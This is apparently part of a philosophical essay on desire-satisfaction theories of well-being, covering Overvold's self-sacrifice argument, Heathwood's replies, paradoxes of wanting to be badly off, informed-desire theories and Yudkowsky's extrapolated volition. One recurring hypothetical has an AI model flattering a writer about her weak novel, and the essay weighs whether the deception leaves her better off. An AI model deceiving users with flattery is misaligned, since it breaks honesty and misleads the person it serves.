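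The theory gives no reason to think the man with the AI companion is worse off. He prefers these evenings to anything else he could do, and he gets them. He would have enjoyed evenings with his friends about as much, and if his desires would have been about as strong and as well satisfied, the two lives are about equally good for him. He once wanted to keep his friends, but if that desire faded as they drifted away, he never wanted them when he didn't have them, so on Heathwood's version none of his desires was frustrated. A global theory would count him as worse off only if he wants a life with friends in it, and he apparently doesn't, since he never regrets how things have gone. An actual-desire theorist can still say that his life has become narrower or less admirable, but not that it has become worse for him, unless she can find a desire that the companion left frustrated.

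Whether the assistant's flattery makes the writer better off depends on what she wants besides praise. If she wants nothing else, it does. Wanting the novel to be good doesn't change this by itself, because the novel is weak whether or not the assistant admits it, so that desire is unsatisfied either way. It would matter if an honest opinion led her to improve the book, or if she wanted not to be deceived about it. If her desire for praise has strength 6 and her desire not to be deceived has strength 9, the flattery leaves her at 6 − 9 = −3, while honesty would have left her at 9 − 6 = 3.

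On the crude theory, the deception counts against the flattery even though the writer never finds out about it. Parfit describes a Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life. Undetected deception is still bad on this theory for a person who strongly wants not to be deceived, but the stranger's recovery does Parfit no good, because his wish for it isn't about his own life. Heathwood objects that a restriction of this kind leaves out the benefit to a devoted fan when the team wins, and suggests counting satisfactions and frustrations only when the person is aware of them. This excludes the stranger's recovery and includes the team's win. But the writer is unaware of the deception, so it no longer counts against the flattery, and the theory implies that she was better off with the praise.

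## Desires that do not aim at one's own good

On the simple desire theory, satisfying a desire can harm someone only by preventing her from getting other things she wants. In most of the cases so far, the person either didn't foresee the loss or couldn't bring herself to act on what she knew. But people also knowingly give up a great deal for their children or for a cause, because that is what they most want to do. If well-being is getting what one wants, it is hard to see how this leaves them worse off.

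### Overvold's argument

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, used such people to argue against theories that identify a person's good with what she most wants to do, all things considered, when she has complete information. These theories count every desire that survives the information, including a desire for someone else's happiness. The argument goes as follows:

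1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what it will cost her, and would have been better off doing something else.
2. Anyone who acts voluntarily does what she most wants to do.
3. If the theory is true, what a fully informed person most wants to do is best for her.
4. So if the theory is true, a fully informed person can never sacrifice herself.
5. But such people can sacrifice themselves, so the theory is false.

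Overvold imagines a man who wants more than anything else to send his four sons to an expensive private college. His only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After careful thought, he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. All four sons finish college and live happily. The father has obviously given up something for them, yet the desire theory implies that he did what was best for himself. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) lists many philosophers who accept the objection, including Richard Brandt, who had once held a theory of this kind. The economist Amartya Sen had already accused desire theories of "definitional egoism".

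If the argument describes the desire theory correctly, a person who knows what she is doing can never be harmed by getting what she most wants. No plausible version of the theory comes closer to ruling out such harm. A cruder version, based on people's actual preferences between lives, rules it out even for people who are uninformed. On that version, if a traveller misreads the length of a layover, the flight he prefers is still best for him simply because he prefers it.

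### Preferring a life and doing well in it

Heathwood replies that the argument works only against desire theorists who rank possible lives by which one the person prefers. They can instead add up the satisfactions and frustrations that each life would contain, as the simple theory does. The father's present preference between the two lives then has no special authority, because it is one of the many desires he would have over the years.

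Suppose the father's desire to see his sons through college has a strength of 50, and the fears and regrets of his last hours come to 10. If he dies, what remains of his life is worth 50 − 10 = 40 to him. If he lives, the frustrated desire subtracts 50, but forty more years with a balance of 10 a year add 400, for a total of 350. He knows this and still prefers the life worth 40, so he makes a very large sacrifice. The gap may be even wider, because Heathwood's 2005 theory requires a person to still want a thing while he gets it, and a man who dies before his sons enrol never has this desire satisfied.

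It seems that an informed person can get what she most wants and be worse off, even if every one of her desires counts toward her well-being. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a kind woman a choice between two lives. In the first, she lives decadently and will enjoy and want that life, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she gets no satisfaction from it. She sees that the first life would satisfy far more of her desires, but she can't bring herself to choose it. Her choice seems perfectly possible, which answers the objection that nobody would prefer a life she clearly saw held less satisfaction for her.

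Many people are drawn to desire theories because these seem to leave a person's good up to her, but Heathwood's reply implies that her considered choice between lives may be mistaken about which is better for her. He points out that her future desires are also her own, so her good still depends on what she cares about. Another objection he raises to ranking lives by preference is that people change their minds about their lives as a whole, so the same life would be good relative to one year and bad relative to another. He thinks this makes no more sense than asking how long a life was relative to a particular time.

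The reply relies on the decades of future satisfactions that the father gives up. Heathwood therefore considers Alice, who gives up only an evening. She badly wants to go dancing with her friends, but she spends Friday night volunteering at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She could leave at any time but doesn't. It seems to follow that she wants to be at the kitchen more than at the disco, and so gets more satisfaction there.

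Heathwood rejects the last step. How good the disco would have been for Alice depends on what she would have wanted once she was there, and she would probably have wanted to keep dancing and thought less about the kitchen. If, as a critic might stipulate, she would have spent the whole night wishing she were serving soup, then the disco would have been a poor evening for her, and she probably gave up little by missing it.

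### Counting only desires about oneself

Overvold concluded that some desires have nothing to do with a person's own good. He considered returning to hedonism but thought that knowledge, power and achievement also benefit people. He preferred to count only desires for outcomes that could not obtain at a given time unless the person existed then. The father's sons can study without him, so his desire that they study doesn't count. The rest of his desires presumably favour staying alive.

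Like Parfit's Success Theory, this restriction excludes remote desires, those about things that may never affect the person's own life. The stranger whom Parfit met on a train can recover whether or not Parfit exists, so Parfit's wish for the recovery doesn't count toward his well-being.

Heathwood's objection about the devoted fan applies here too, since her team can win without her. Overvold answers that outside events can affect a person's welfare through her desires about herself. For example, the fan may also want to enjoy herself, and the win helps her do that. But she may care much more about the result than about her own enjoyment, and on Overvold's answer only the weaker desire counts toward her welfare.

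The restriction also leaves some sacrifices unexplained. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, quotes Robert Adams's observation that someone may tell the truth, or refuse to abase herself, even when this leaves her much worse off and benefits nobody else. She wants to be truthful herself, which requires that she exist. Overvold's theory would therefore count this desire in full, and if it was her strongest, the theory implies that she lost nothing.

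### Being drawn to something and merely choosing it

The 2019 paper also gives a harder case than Alice's. Two friends are down to the last slice of pizza. One of them badly wants it but tells the other that she couldn't eat another thing. Her craving lasts all evening, yet she never wishes that she had taken the slice. She did what she most wanted to do, and went on wanting to have done it. Unlike the father, she hasn't given up years of other satisfactions, but she still seems to have acted slightly against her own interest.

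Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, for whatever reason, so what she voluntarily does is always what she most wanted to do. In the other sense, she wants only what genuinely attracts her, and only as strongly as it attracts her. Justin Gosling illustrates the difference with a man who longs to be out in the country air but goes, with a sinking heart, to comfort a depressed acquaintance. In the behavioural sense, he wanted to make the visit more than he wanted to be in the country, but in the other sense he can truthfully say that he didn't want to make it at all.

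According to Heathwood, only genuine attraction matters to well-being. Suppose a woman gives her friend a pizza. If the pizza attracted her and giving it away did not, her generosity left her worse off. If she was glad to see her friend eat it, and would have felt guilty eating it herself, giving it away might have been best for her. Heathwood accepts this, and thinks it shows why a theory shouldn't simply exclude desires that come from a person's ideals.

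Overvold's argument then fails at the step from what people voluntarily do to what is good for them. He anticipated the objection that people sometimes act from duty rather than desire, and replied that he meant "want" to cover any motive. But a desire theorist need not hold that getting what one wants in this broad sense is good for one. In *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) challenges the argument's psychological assumptions more directly, denying that desires always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If he is right, someone can voluntarily act on the weaker of two desires.

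The distinction also helps with the case of a smoker who resolves to quit, fights constant cravings for a month, and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Throughout that month he had what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, which was not to smoke. But the month was miserable, and he would have been better off smoking, since he didn't live long enough to gain anything from abstaining. Heathwood's theory gives this result because cigarettes attracted him and abstaining didn't.

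Fred Feldman gives another example. Lois overhears someone at a museum say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur, and realises that she wouldn't want that either. She would pay more to avoid it than to get almost anything else, so in the behavioural sense she has acquired a very strong desire, which is already satisfied. Yet she is no better off than if she had never thought about it. Her desire comes with no feeling, because she knows there is no danger.

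Heathwood also uses the distinction to solve a problem for desire theorists. Parfit handled the case of the addictive drug by counting only desires about one's life as a whole. But someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto himself to save five strangers may prefer his shortened life as a whole, and so may the father with the insurance policy. Parfit's approach then implies that neither man made a sacrifice. Adding up all desires avoids that result but seems to make the drug a benefit. If we add up only genuine attractions, both men made sacrifices and the drug is not a benefit, provided that the injections hold no appeal.

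If this is correct, a fully informed person can get what she most wants, in the sense of what she would choose, and be worse off at the time she gets it. The man with the AI companion is not an example, because he enjoys his evenings. But someone who opened the same app every night out of habit, without enjoying it, would gain nothing from using the app itself, even though he kept choosing it.

The restriction may exclude too much. Heathwood imagines a being that pursues goals but never feels enthusiasm for any of them. It wins a game of chess as IBM's Deep Blue did, and would not have minded losing. He accepts that the win does it no good, and that nothing could. It is harder to accept that a fair settlement would do no good to a conscientious official who has worked towards it for years with grim determination but no enthusiasm. Heathwood could reply that she would mind failing, and that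 minding is more than a disposition to try. The restriction also brings the desire theory close to hedonism, since he holds that anyone who is drawn to something and believes she has it thereby takes pleasure in it.

### Preferences as evidence

Economists often define welfare in terms of choice. D. M. Winch considers a person better off if he is in a position that he has chosen. Economists like such definitions partly because choices are easier to measure than attraction, but Heathwood remarks that this doesn't indicate that the definitions are true. Under Winch's definition, the father with the insurance policy sacrificed nothing, because he chose his position.

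Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, thinks preferences are evidence of welfare but do not constitute it. They are good evidence when people are trying to benefit themselves, know the relevant facts and are good judges of their own interests. The father was not trying to benefit himself, so his choice shows what he cared about most but very little about what was good for him. For the same reason, Parfit's wish about the stranger is not evidence about Parfit's welfare. The woman who ordered the supplement was trying to benefit herself, but her preference was not good evidence because she didn't know the supplement would damage her liver.

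Hausman's view needs no rule about which desires count to handle self-sacrifice and remote desires, because it gives up the desire theory's claim that satisfying a desire is good in itself. But it leaves open what well-being is. One can often use evidence without a theory of what it is evidence of, as doctors took fever as a sign of illness long before they knew about germs, but the lack of a theory matters for the man with the companion. He is choosing for himself and has no false beliefs, so his preference is some evidence that the companion is good for him. The strength of that evidence depends on how well he judges his own interests. He judges them badly if friendship is good for people whether or not they want it, and we can't tell from his preference whether it is.

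### Wanting to be badly off

The father and the woman with the pizza want something else more than they want to do well, but neither wants to do badly. Richard Kraut describes a man who wants to be badly off. He feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job, which makes him miserable. Satisfying this desire surely does him no good, if that is true of any desire.

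In his 2005 paper on defective desires, Heathwood replies that the simple theory already explains why the job is bad for the man. Being bored involves wanting to be doing something else, so his days are full of frustrated desires. His one satisfied desire is to be badly off. Satisfying it is good for him in itself, but it must count for less than all the frustrations together. Otherwise he wouldn't be badly off, and the desire wouldn't be satisfied.

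Desire theorists might also reply by distinguishing two senses of "want". Kraut grants that the man doesn't want to punish himself "in any ordinary sense", but he thinks desire theorists can't use this point because they count whatever people voluntarily seek as something they want. Heathwood can use it under his 2019 theory, at least if neither the job nor the misery attracts the man.

The simple theory leads to a paradox when a desire to be badly off is strong enough. Heathwood imagines someone who suffers two frustrations of intensity 3 at the same moment, which would by themselves make his welfare −6. He also wants, with intensity 10, to have negative welfare at that moment. If this desire is satisfied, it adds 10 and raises his welfare to +4, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, it subtracts 10 and lowers his welfare to −16, so the desire is satisfied. The theory therefore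 implies that the desire is satisfied if and only if it is not.

This paradox arises only in a limited range of cases. Let *b* be the balance of the person's other desires and *d* the strength of his desire for negative welfare. The desire can be satisfied without contradiction only if *b* + *d* is below zero, and frustrated only if *b* − *d* is zero or more. If *d* is 10, neither is possible when *b* is at least −10 but less than 10. Kraut's man may well be outside this range. If his job makes *b* −30, satisfying the desire raises his welfare to −20, so he is badly off, as he wished. Bradley (2006), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, notes that the paradox requires a life close to the threshold between good and bad. Such cases must be rare, but a theory of what well-being is has to be consistent about possible people as well as actual ones.

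### Whether the paradox refutes the theory

Heathwood argues that everybody faces paradoxes of this kind, whatever their theory of well-being. Suppose a person's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. That desire, too, is satisfied if and only if it is not, and the example doesn't involve welfare. Perhaps nobody can have just one desire, or perhaps the contradiction shows that nobody can have this particular desire. Heathwood expects that whatever solves this paradox will also solve the desire theorist's version.

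Bradley claims that no defence of this or any other kind fully succeeds. His example is a man called Epimenides, who wants an apple with intensity 5, doesn't get it, and wants with intensity 10 that his life go badly. A hedonist can work out how well Epimenides's life went by adding up its pleasure and pain. Only desire theorists and their allies find anything impossible about him, and Bradley objects to their ruling out a desire because it causes problems for their theory. *A Paradox for Some Theories of Welfare* (2008), a blog post that borrows Bradley's title, explains that the paradox threatens not just desire theories but any theory on which welfare depends on both a person's attitudes and whether the things those attitudes are about are true. That includes a form of hedonism on which pleasure in something counts for more when the thing is real.

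Hedonism seems to me to pose a real difficulty for Heathwood's reply. Everyone has to account for the man who wants none of his desires satisfied, but a hedonist can do so without leaving anyone's welfare in doubt.

Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, considers the best argument that nobody can want to be badly off. If a desire is a disposition to bring about certain possible worlds, it must sort worlds consistently into desired and undesired, and on the simple theory a desire to be badly off can't do this. On this view, a man who claims to want to be badly off must really want something else, such as to frustrate all his ordinary desires. Skow finds this strained. Someone full of self-loathing in a bar may know what welfare is and want his own to be negative without having a view about which theory of it is true. The same approach would also have to rule out combinations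 of desires that look harmless. If Ann wants only for Bob to be well off, and Bob wants only for Ann to be badly off, the simple theory gives no consistent answer about who is well off.

Skow therefore lets desires be satisfied to a degree, from 1 for complete satisfaction down to −1 for complete frustration. A desire's contribution to welfare is its intensity multiplied by this degree. Suppose that welfare at a moment can range from −50 to 50, and that the desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 1 at −50, 0 at zero and −1 at 50, with a straight line between them. The man whose other desires come to −6 then has a welfare *W* such that

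*W* = −6 + 10 × (−*W*/50).

The solution is *W* = −5. At that level his desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.1, which adds 1 to the −6. He is badly off and has a little of what he wanted, without contradiction. Any degree of satisfaction that falls continuously as welfare rises will match the welfare level at some point, so neither the straight line nor the limits of 50 are essential.

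Some desires can plausibly be nearly satisfied. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer has come close, and Skow suspects that this desire is satisfied to some positive degree. He admits that he has no general account of what determines the degree, or of the point at which near-satisfaction begins to count in a person's favour. His theory also implies that nobody can have a desire to be badly off that is completely satisfied whenever their well-being is negative and not satisfied at all otherwise. So he too denies that people can have certain desires, although the all-or-nothing desire he rules out is less familiar than the one in the bar.

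Another way out is to base well-being on what people judge to be good for them instead of on what they desire. Dale Dorsey's theory does this and requires the judgements to be coherent. It is incoherent to judge that something is good for oneself precisely because it is bad for oneself, so the theory excludes Epimenides's second attitude. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, accepts that this avoids the old paradox but constructs another. Pythagoras has made many judgements about what is good for him, and exactly nine of them have come true. He also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of his judgements about his own good came true. If this judgement comes true, it is the tenth to do so, and so it doesn't come true, but if it doesn't, only nine have come true, and so it does.

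Pythagoras's judgement is eccentric but not confused, and it would cause no trouble if only eight others had come true. Davies compares him to a customer who wants two cakes and can afford only one. Both are unlucky, whereas someone who loves Julia Child's recipes and hates French cooking is incoherent, since Child's recipes are French. Counting only judgements that survive full consideration doesn't help either. Pythagoras may have first believed that ten was unlucky, but he now wants to avoid it for its own sake, and learning that nothing bad will happen wouldn't change his mind. A version with desires in place of judgements works the same way. It isn't obvious that Skow's method can handle that version, because Pythagoras cares about the number of satisfied desires, which changes in whole steps and not continuously.

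A theorist could leave out any attitude that can't in fact be satisfied along with the person's others. But someone who wants to be both a chef and an accountant would then lose nothing by having to choose, because whichever ambition she gave up would no longer count. The theorist could instead leave out only the attitudes that lead to contradiction. Davies wants an independent reason for doing so, and points out that Pythagoras can fairly insist that he really does value staying below ten.

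## Theories that count informed desires

The father with the life insurance policy knew what he was giving up, but more often, people who end up worse off for getting what they wanted were mistaken about what they wanted. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage is doomed. People can also fail to want something they would love, as when someone who has never tasted pineapple has no wish to eat it. Because of such cases, many philosophers who base well-being on desire count informed desires instead of actual ones.

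### From Sidgwick to Brandt

Sidgwick considered identifying a person's good with what she would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The forecast has to be emotional because the woman might know that she and her sweetheart will quarrel and still have no idea how wearing it is to quarrel every evening for years. Sidgwick did not adopt the theory, but his discussion inspired Rawls, who in 1971 identified a person's good with the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. The economist John Harsanyi wrote in 1982 that what someone rationally wants is what he would prefer if he had all the relevant information, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose. The last condition is useful because a drunk or grieving person may know all the facts and still choose badly.

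Theories that count informed desires can also handle cases that Parfit's appeal to global desires cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He can stay in the monastery or leave to become a cook or a gardener, but he has no conception of life outside, so he stays. His preference is about his life as a whole, yet he might have been better off as a gardener.

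Richard Brandt described a process for testing desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments, without anyone telling her what she ought to want. Her desire is rational if it survives. Suppose a man has dreaded all dogs since one bit him when he was three. If he keeps vividly reminding himself that his neighbour's old spaniel has never hurt anyone, his dread may fade, and Brandt would then call it irrational.

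According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a critical chapter on the theory, this process separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, which is not the same as separating rational desires from irrational ones. The objection has some force, because if no amount of reflection shifts the man's dread, it passes Brandt's test, yet this seems to show only how badly the dog frightened him.

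### Three versions of the theory

"Informed desires" can mean at least three things:

- On the survival version, what counts is the satisfaction of desires that a person actually has and would keep if she were fully informed.
- On the hypothetical version, what counts is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed, even if she doesn't want it now.
- On the advisor version, what counts is whatever her fully informed self would want her actual self to want, given her actual circumstances and limitations.

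Brandt's test fits the survival version most naturally, while Sidgwick and Harsanyi wrote about the desires a person would have. Peter Railton (1986) set out the advisor version in *Moral Realism*. He imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and flawless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. Railton calls the improved person A+. One learns what is good for A by asking A+ what he would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual position.

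Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country. He wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. But he doesn't want clear fluids and would find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want himself to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place.

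The survival version can explain what is wrong with the milk, since Lonnie would presumably stop wanting it if he knew what it would do. But he has no desire for clear fluids that could survive, so this version can't count drinking them as good in itself, only as a means to feeling better, which he does want. The hypothetical version runs into trouble because information may change what a person needs. A traveller who had known all about dehydration would probably have drunk enough in the first place and would want no remedy for himself. Railton avoids this problem by having the informed Lonnie choose for the uninformed one, given the latter's present condition and tastes.

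Railton also uses knowledge to illustrate the problem. A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all there is, but learning more might still be good for A. In an everyday example from a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self has no desire to look it up because she already knows.

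An actual-desire theorist can also say that the milk would harm Lonnie, because he wants to feel well more than he wants milk, so his case does not refute the simple theory. Railton uses the case partly to show that interests explain things. He compares Lonnie with Tad, a traveller in the same condition who happens to want clear fluids and drinks them. Both men act on what they want, but Tad perks up while Lonnie remains listless, and Railton explains the difference by how well their wants match their interests. Believing that the milk was good for him would not have helped Lonnie.

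Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, states the advisor version as the view that something is good for a person if his informed self wants him to desire it. But an insomniac's informed self might want him to stop desiring sleep, because the desire keeps him awake, even though sleep would still be good for him. Sobel (1997), in a review of an article on Sidgwick, suggests it may be better to ask what the informed self wants the uninformed self to have.

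### How a satisfied desire can be bad in itself

On an informed-desire theory, but not on the simple theory, satisfying a basic desire may do a person no good or even be bad in itself.

Suppose the woman's desire to marry her sweetheart has a strength of 8, and she turns down a job abroad that she wants with a strength of 3. During the first year of the marriage, while she still wants to be married to him, her well-being on the simple theory is 8 − 3 = 5. If she had taken the job and spent the year longing for him, it would have been 3 − 8 = −5. On the survival version, the desire to marry him doesn't count, because she would lose it if she knew what he was like. The year of marriage then comes to −3 and the year abroad to 3. If she would have been averse to the marriage with a strength of 6 once informed, the totals on the hypothetical version are −9 and 9. The advisor version doesn't require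 these sums, because her informed self can compare the two lives directly and tell her to take the job.

This may seem wrong if the first year is happy. If she had died at the end of it, the year might seem to have been good for her, much as quenching his thirst seems good for the man at the polluted river if he is about to die anyway. An informed-desire theorist can agree, because full information would in that case include the fact that the marriage will last for one happy year, and someone who knew this might well want it.

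The theory also relies on a guess about how information would change a person's desires. Heathwood, in his survey of desire theories, imagines craving a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He would probably lose his appetite if he knew, but some cravings persist despite such knowledge. If this one did, a defender of the survival version would have to count eating the pie as good in itself and explain the harm by its effects. A defender of the simple theory has to say this whether or not the craving would survive.

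If a person is already fully informed and reasons well, her desires need no correction, so on all three versions, getting what she most wants for herself does not leave her worse off. The words "for herself" matter because, as Sobel notes, informed-desire theorists have traditionally excluded some desires to allow for self-sacrifice, though it has proved difficult to say which.

The theory therefore gives no grounds for objecting to a grass-counter who knows everything about mathematics and still prefers counting grass. Heathwood sees no reason why full information must remove the desire to count grass or torture kittens. He mentions the suspicion that people who expect it to are tacitly assuming that becoming informed also removes desires for things that aren't worth having, an assumption that would mean giving up the desire theory. Railton accepts that cruel or philistine pursuits could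 be part of someone's good and, like Heathwood, criticises them by other standards.

### Knowing better and doing it anyway

A fully informed person may still fail to do what he knows is best for him. Suppose a student with an exam at nine asks his assistant at midnight to play another episode of a series. He knows he will be exhausted, he can vividly imagine sitting in front of the exam paper unable to think, and he would prefer to go to bed. He watches the episode anyway and is worse off for getting what he chose. More information wouldn't have helped. Railton allows for such people. Someone who learns that his informed self would not want him to want something has a new doubt about acting on the desire, but the desire may remain.

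Robert Shaver argued in 1997 that weakness of will is a problem for the theory, since what an informed person would do in a weak moment might not be good for her. In Sobel's view, the theory avoids this problem because it is about what the informed person prefers, not what she chooses, and the student prefers to sleep.

The reply requires a way to tell what the student prefers when his strongest urge at midnight is to keep watching. An economist who defines preference by choice can't distinguish what he prefers from what he chooses. Sobel suggests counting desires that are stable over time, or asking what the informed self wants for the uninformed self. With either suggestion, the theory correctly implies that the episode was bad for the student. He was harmed by getting what he chose and asked for, which differed from what he most wanted on reflection.

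### Benefits that a person does not want

The hypothetical and advisor versions can count something as good for a person who has no desire for it. Griffin thought this was a mistake in the case of acquired tastes. Perhaps he would want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but giving it to him before he has acquired the taste doesn't benefit him. The hypothetical version seems to imply that it does. The advisor version can avoid this, because an informed Griffin who loves caviar needn't want his actual self, who dislikes it, to have any.

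Roger Crisp, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, thinks that a desire theorist should not count any benefit that satisfies no actual desire. He argues that a theory with such benefits is really an objective-list theory "with a desire-based epistemology", in which informed desires are a way of finding out what is good for people, including people who don't want it. Crisp allows that someone might say the hypothetical desire is what makes the thing good. He would classify this as a claim about the basis of value, and insists that a desire account of well-being must be about actual desires.

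Sobel thinks that people can benefit from things they don't yet want, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. He also denies that such benefits are alien to them. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might give them new desires.

However, these examples don't show that anyone benefits without an actual desire. Once the man tastes the pineapple, he will presumably want to go on eating it. The monk would come to want his life in the garden, and Lonnie wants to feel better while he grimaces at the clear fluids. The simple theory already counts desires that people acquire later, so it can explain these benefits. Refuting Crisp would take an example in which something benefits a person who never wants it or anything it brings, and it is hard to think of one that isn't more like Griffin's caviar.

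Railton's theory is closer to Crisp's description than one might expect. He holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus's wishes are a reliable sign of Lonnie's interests but don't determine them, just as a well-informed physicist's estimate of uranium's decay rate doesn't determine that rate. But someone with a different constitution may have different interests, whereas most objective lists are meant to apply to everyone.

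### Whether desires need correcting at all

Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, argues that theorists had no good reason to stop basing well-being on actual desires. He rejects two reasons they might give: that people have desires that rest on false beliefs, and that people lack desires they would have if they had more true beliefs.

Many desires that seem to rest on false beliefs are desires for a means to something else. In crazy88's example, someone wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. Murphy denies that there are any merely instrumental desires. If he is right, the man wants water, or wants to quench his thirst, but has no separate desire for what is in the glass. Drinking the bleach would then satisfy none of his desires, so the simple theory can explain why he shouldn't drink it without correcting them.

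Other desires arise from a false belief but no longer depend on it. *Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), a blog post, discusses a man who came to want Joe to suffer because he thought Joe had injured him, but who now wants this for its own sake, even if Joe is innocent. Telling him the truth wouldn't remove the desire, so an informed-desire theorist has to count it too. This is a problem for the argument for informed desires, because the simple theory already excludes desires for means that depend on a false belief, and correcting the belief doesn't change desires that no longer depend on it.

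Donald Hubin makes a related point about advice. A friend who knows little about finance wants only to make as much money as possible, and believes that Megamotors is a good investment. If you knew the shares were about to crash, it would be perverse to recommend them because she believes in them. She wants advice that serves her ends, and you can use your own knowledge to give it without asking what ends she would have if she knew more. Sobel concedes that a theory based on actual basic desires might fit our judgements about as well as one based on informed desires.

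David Enoch argued in 2005 that a desire theorist has no justification for correcting desires. It makes sense to charge a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would not have this reason to charge it. Likewise, if our desires make things good for us, it is unclear what informing them would improve.

Sobel replies that the information describes what the options are like without presupposing which is best. To find out which ice cream someone likes most, a careful tester might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and vary their order. This gives her an accurate impression of each flavour without assuming that she ought to like any of them. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not for that thing, so the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she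 imagines.

Her case is harder for Murphy than the bleach case, because she may want the marriage for its own sake and still want it only because she is wrong about what it is like. He could say that she really wants a happy marriage, which she won't get. But if she wants this particular marriage however it turns out, the simple theory implies that it is good for her for as long as she wants it. She will probably stop wanting it once she finds out what it is like, so the theories' implications differ most for people who never find out.

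### Extrapolating one person's volition

An AI meant to act on informed desires would need a way to work out what they are. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. He introduces the idea with a single person, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls the choice of box A Fred's decision and says that Fred's volition is for box B.

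Yudkowsky gives several explanations of why handing Fred box A wouldn't help him: Fred would be happier with box B, he would later wish he had chosen it, he wanted whichever box held the diamond, and he would have chosen B if he had known. These explanations all support giving Fred box B, but in other cases they could support different choices. A hedonist would care about Fred's happiness, a simple desire theorist could cite his actual desire for the diamond, and only the last explanation requires asking what a better-informed Fred would choose.

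To extrapolate Fred's volition, the AI would combine a model of Fred's mind with its own knowledge and predict what he would want. Yudkowsky describes three ways in which this gets harder:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. There might be a 30 per cent chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is inconsistency. Fred might not want a banana if he gets one, and might complain indignantly if he doesn't.
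- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to Fred as he is now. He would readily accept that he wants box B, but he might need years of education to see the point of some wishes, and others would be incomprehensible to him.

The procedure corrects more than factual mistakes. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. If his hatred lessened, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition, though he regards this as a longer extrapolation than the one about the boxes. This conclusion relies on Fred's wishes about what kind of person to be, so only giving him more facts might lead to a different one.

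Yudkowsky doesn't think people should extrapolate each other's wishes very far, because they predict each other badly and are too eager to interfere for someone's own good. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept Fred's decision. But Yudkowsky holds that a genie would not be helping Fred if it warned him that a wish was dangerous and then granted it because he angrily told it to follow orders.

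crazy88 and the co-author point out that extrapolation is meant as a way of finding out what is good for a person, whereas ideal-advisor theories are meant to define it. A method can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. A comment under their post describes how it might work for the glass of bleach. An accurate model of the man predicts that he will drink it. If the AI can separate what he values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own, run the model again and conclude that he should have water. This works well when the only mistake is about what is in a glass, but separating values from beliefs is much harder when someone misjudges what a marriage or a life in a monastery would be like.

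### What the theory implies for the three requests

On every version of the theory, the supplement was bad for the woman who ordered it. Her desire for energy would probably survive full information, so the survival version gives the same totals as the simple theory. If she were fully informed, she would not want to take a supplement that would harm her liver, and she would not want her uninformed self to take it either.

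The man with the AI companion has no false beliefs about what he is getting, but he may not be fully informed, because he may never have vividly imagined the next ten years with his friends. If he did imagine them and still preferred the companion, an informed-desire theorist could find no harm. If he would then prefer his friends, he is worse off without them on the hypothetical and advisor versions, even though he never regrets it. On the survival version, the companion might do him no good, while a life in which he kept his friends and still wanted them would contain something that counts. He is content in every case, so his contentment doesn't settle which of these is true.

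The writer's case depends on which version one adopts. If she were fully informed, she would know that her novel is weak and that the assistant praised it only because she asked for praise. On the survival version, the praise is worth nothing to her if her desire for it wouldn't survive learning this. The hypothetical version gives little help in choosing between flattery and honesty, because a fully informed writer already knows that the novel is weak and doesn't need to be told. On the advisor version, the fully informed writer chooses for her uninformed self. She might want her uninformed self to hear the truth so that she can write a better book. But if she knew that her uninformed self would never improve and would be crushed to find out, she might prefer to let her enjoy the praise.

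## Objections to the ideal advisor and the replies

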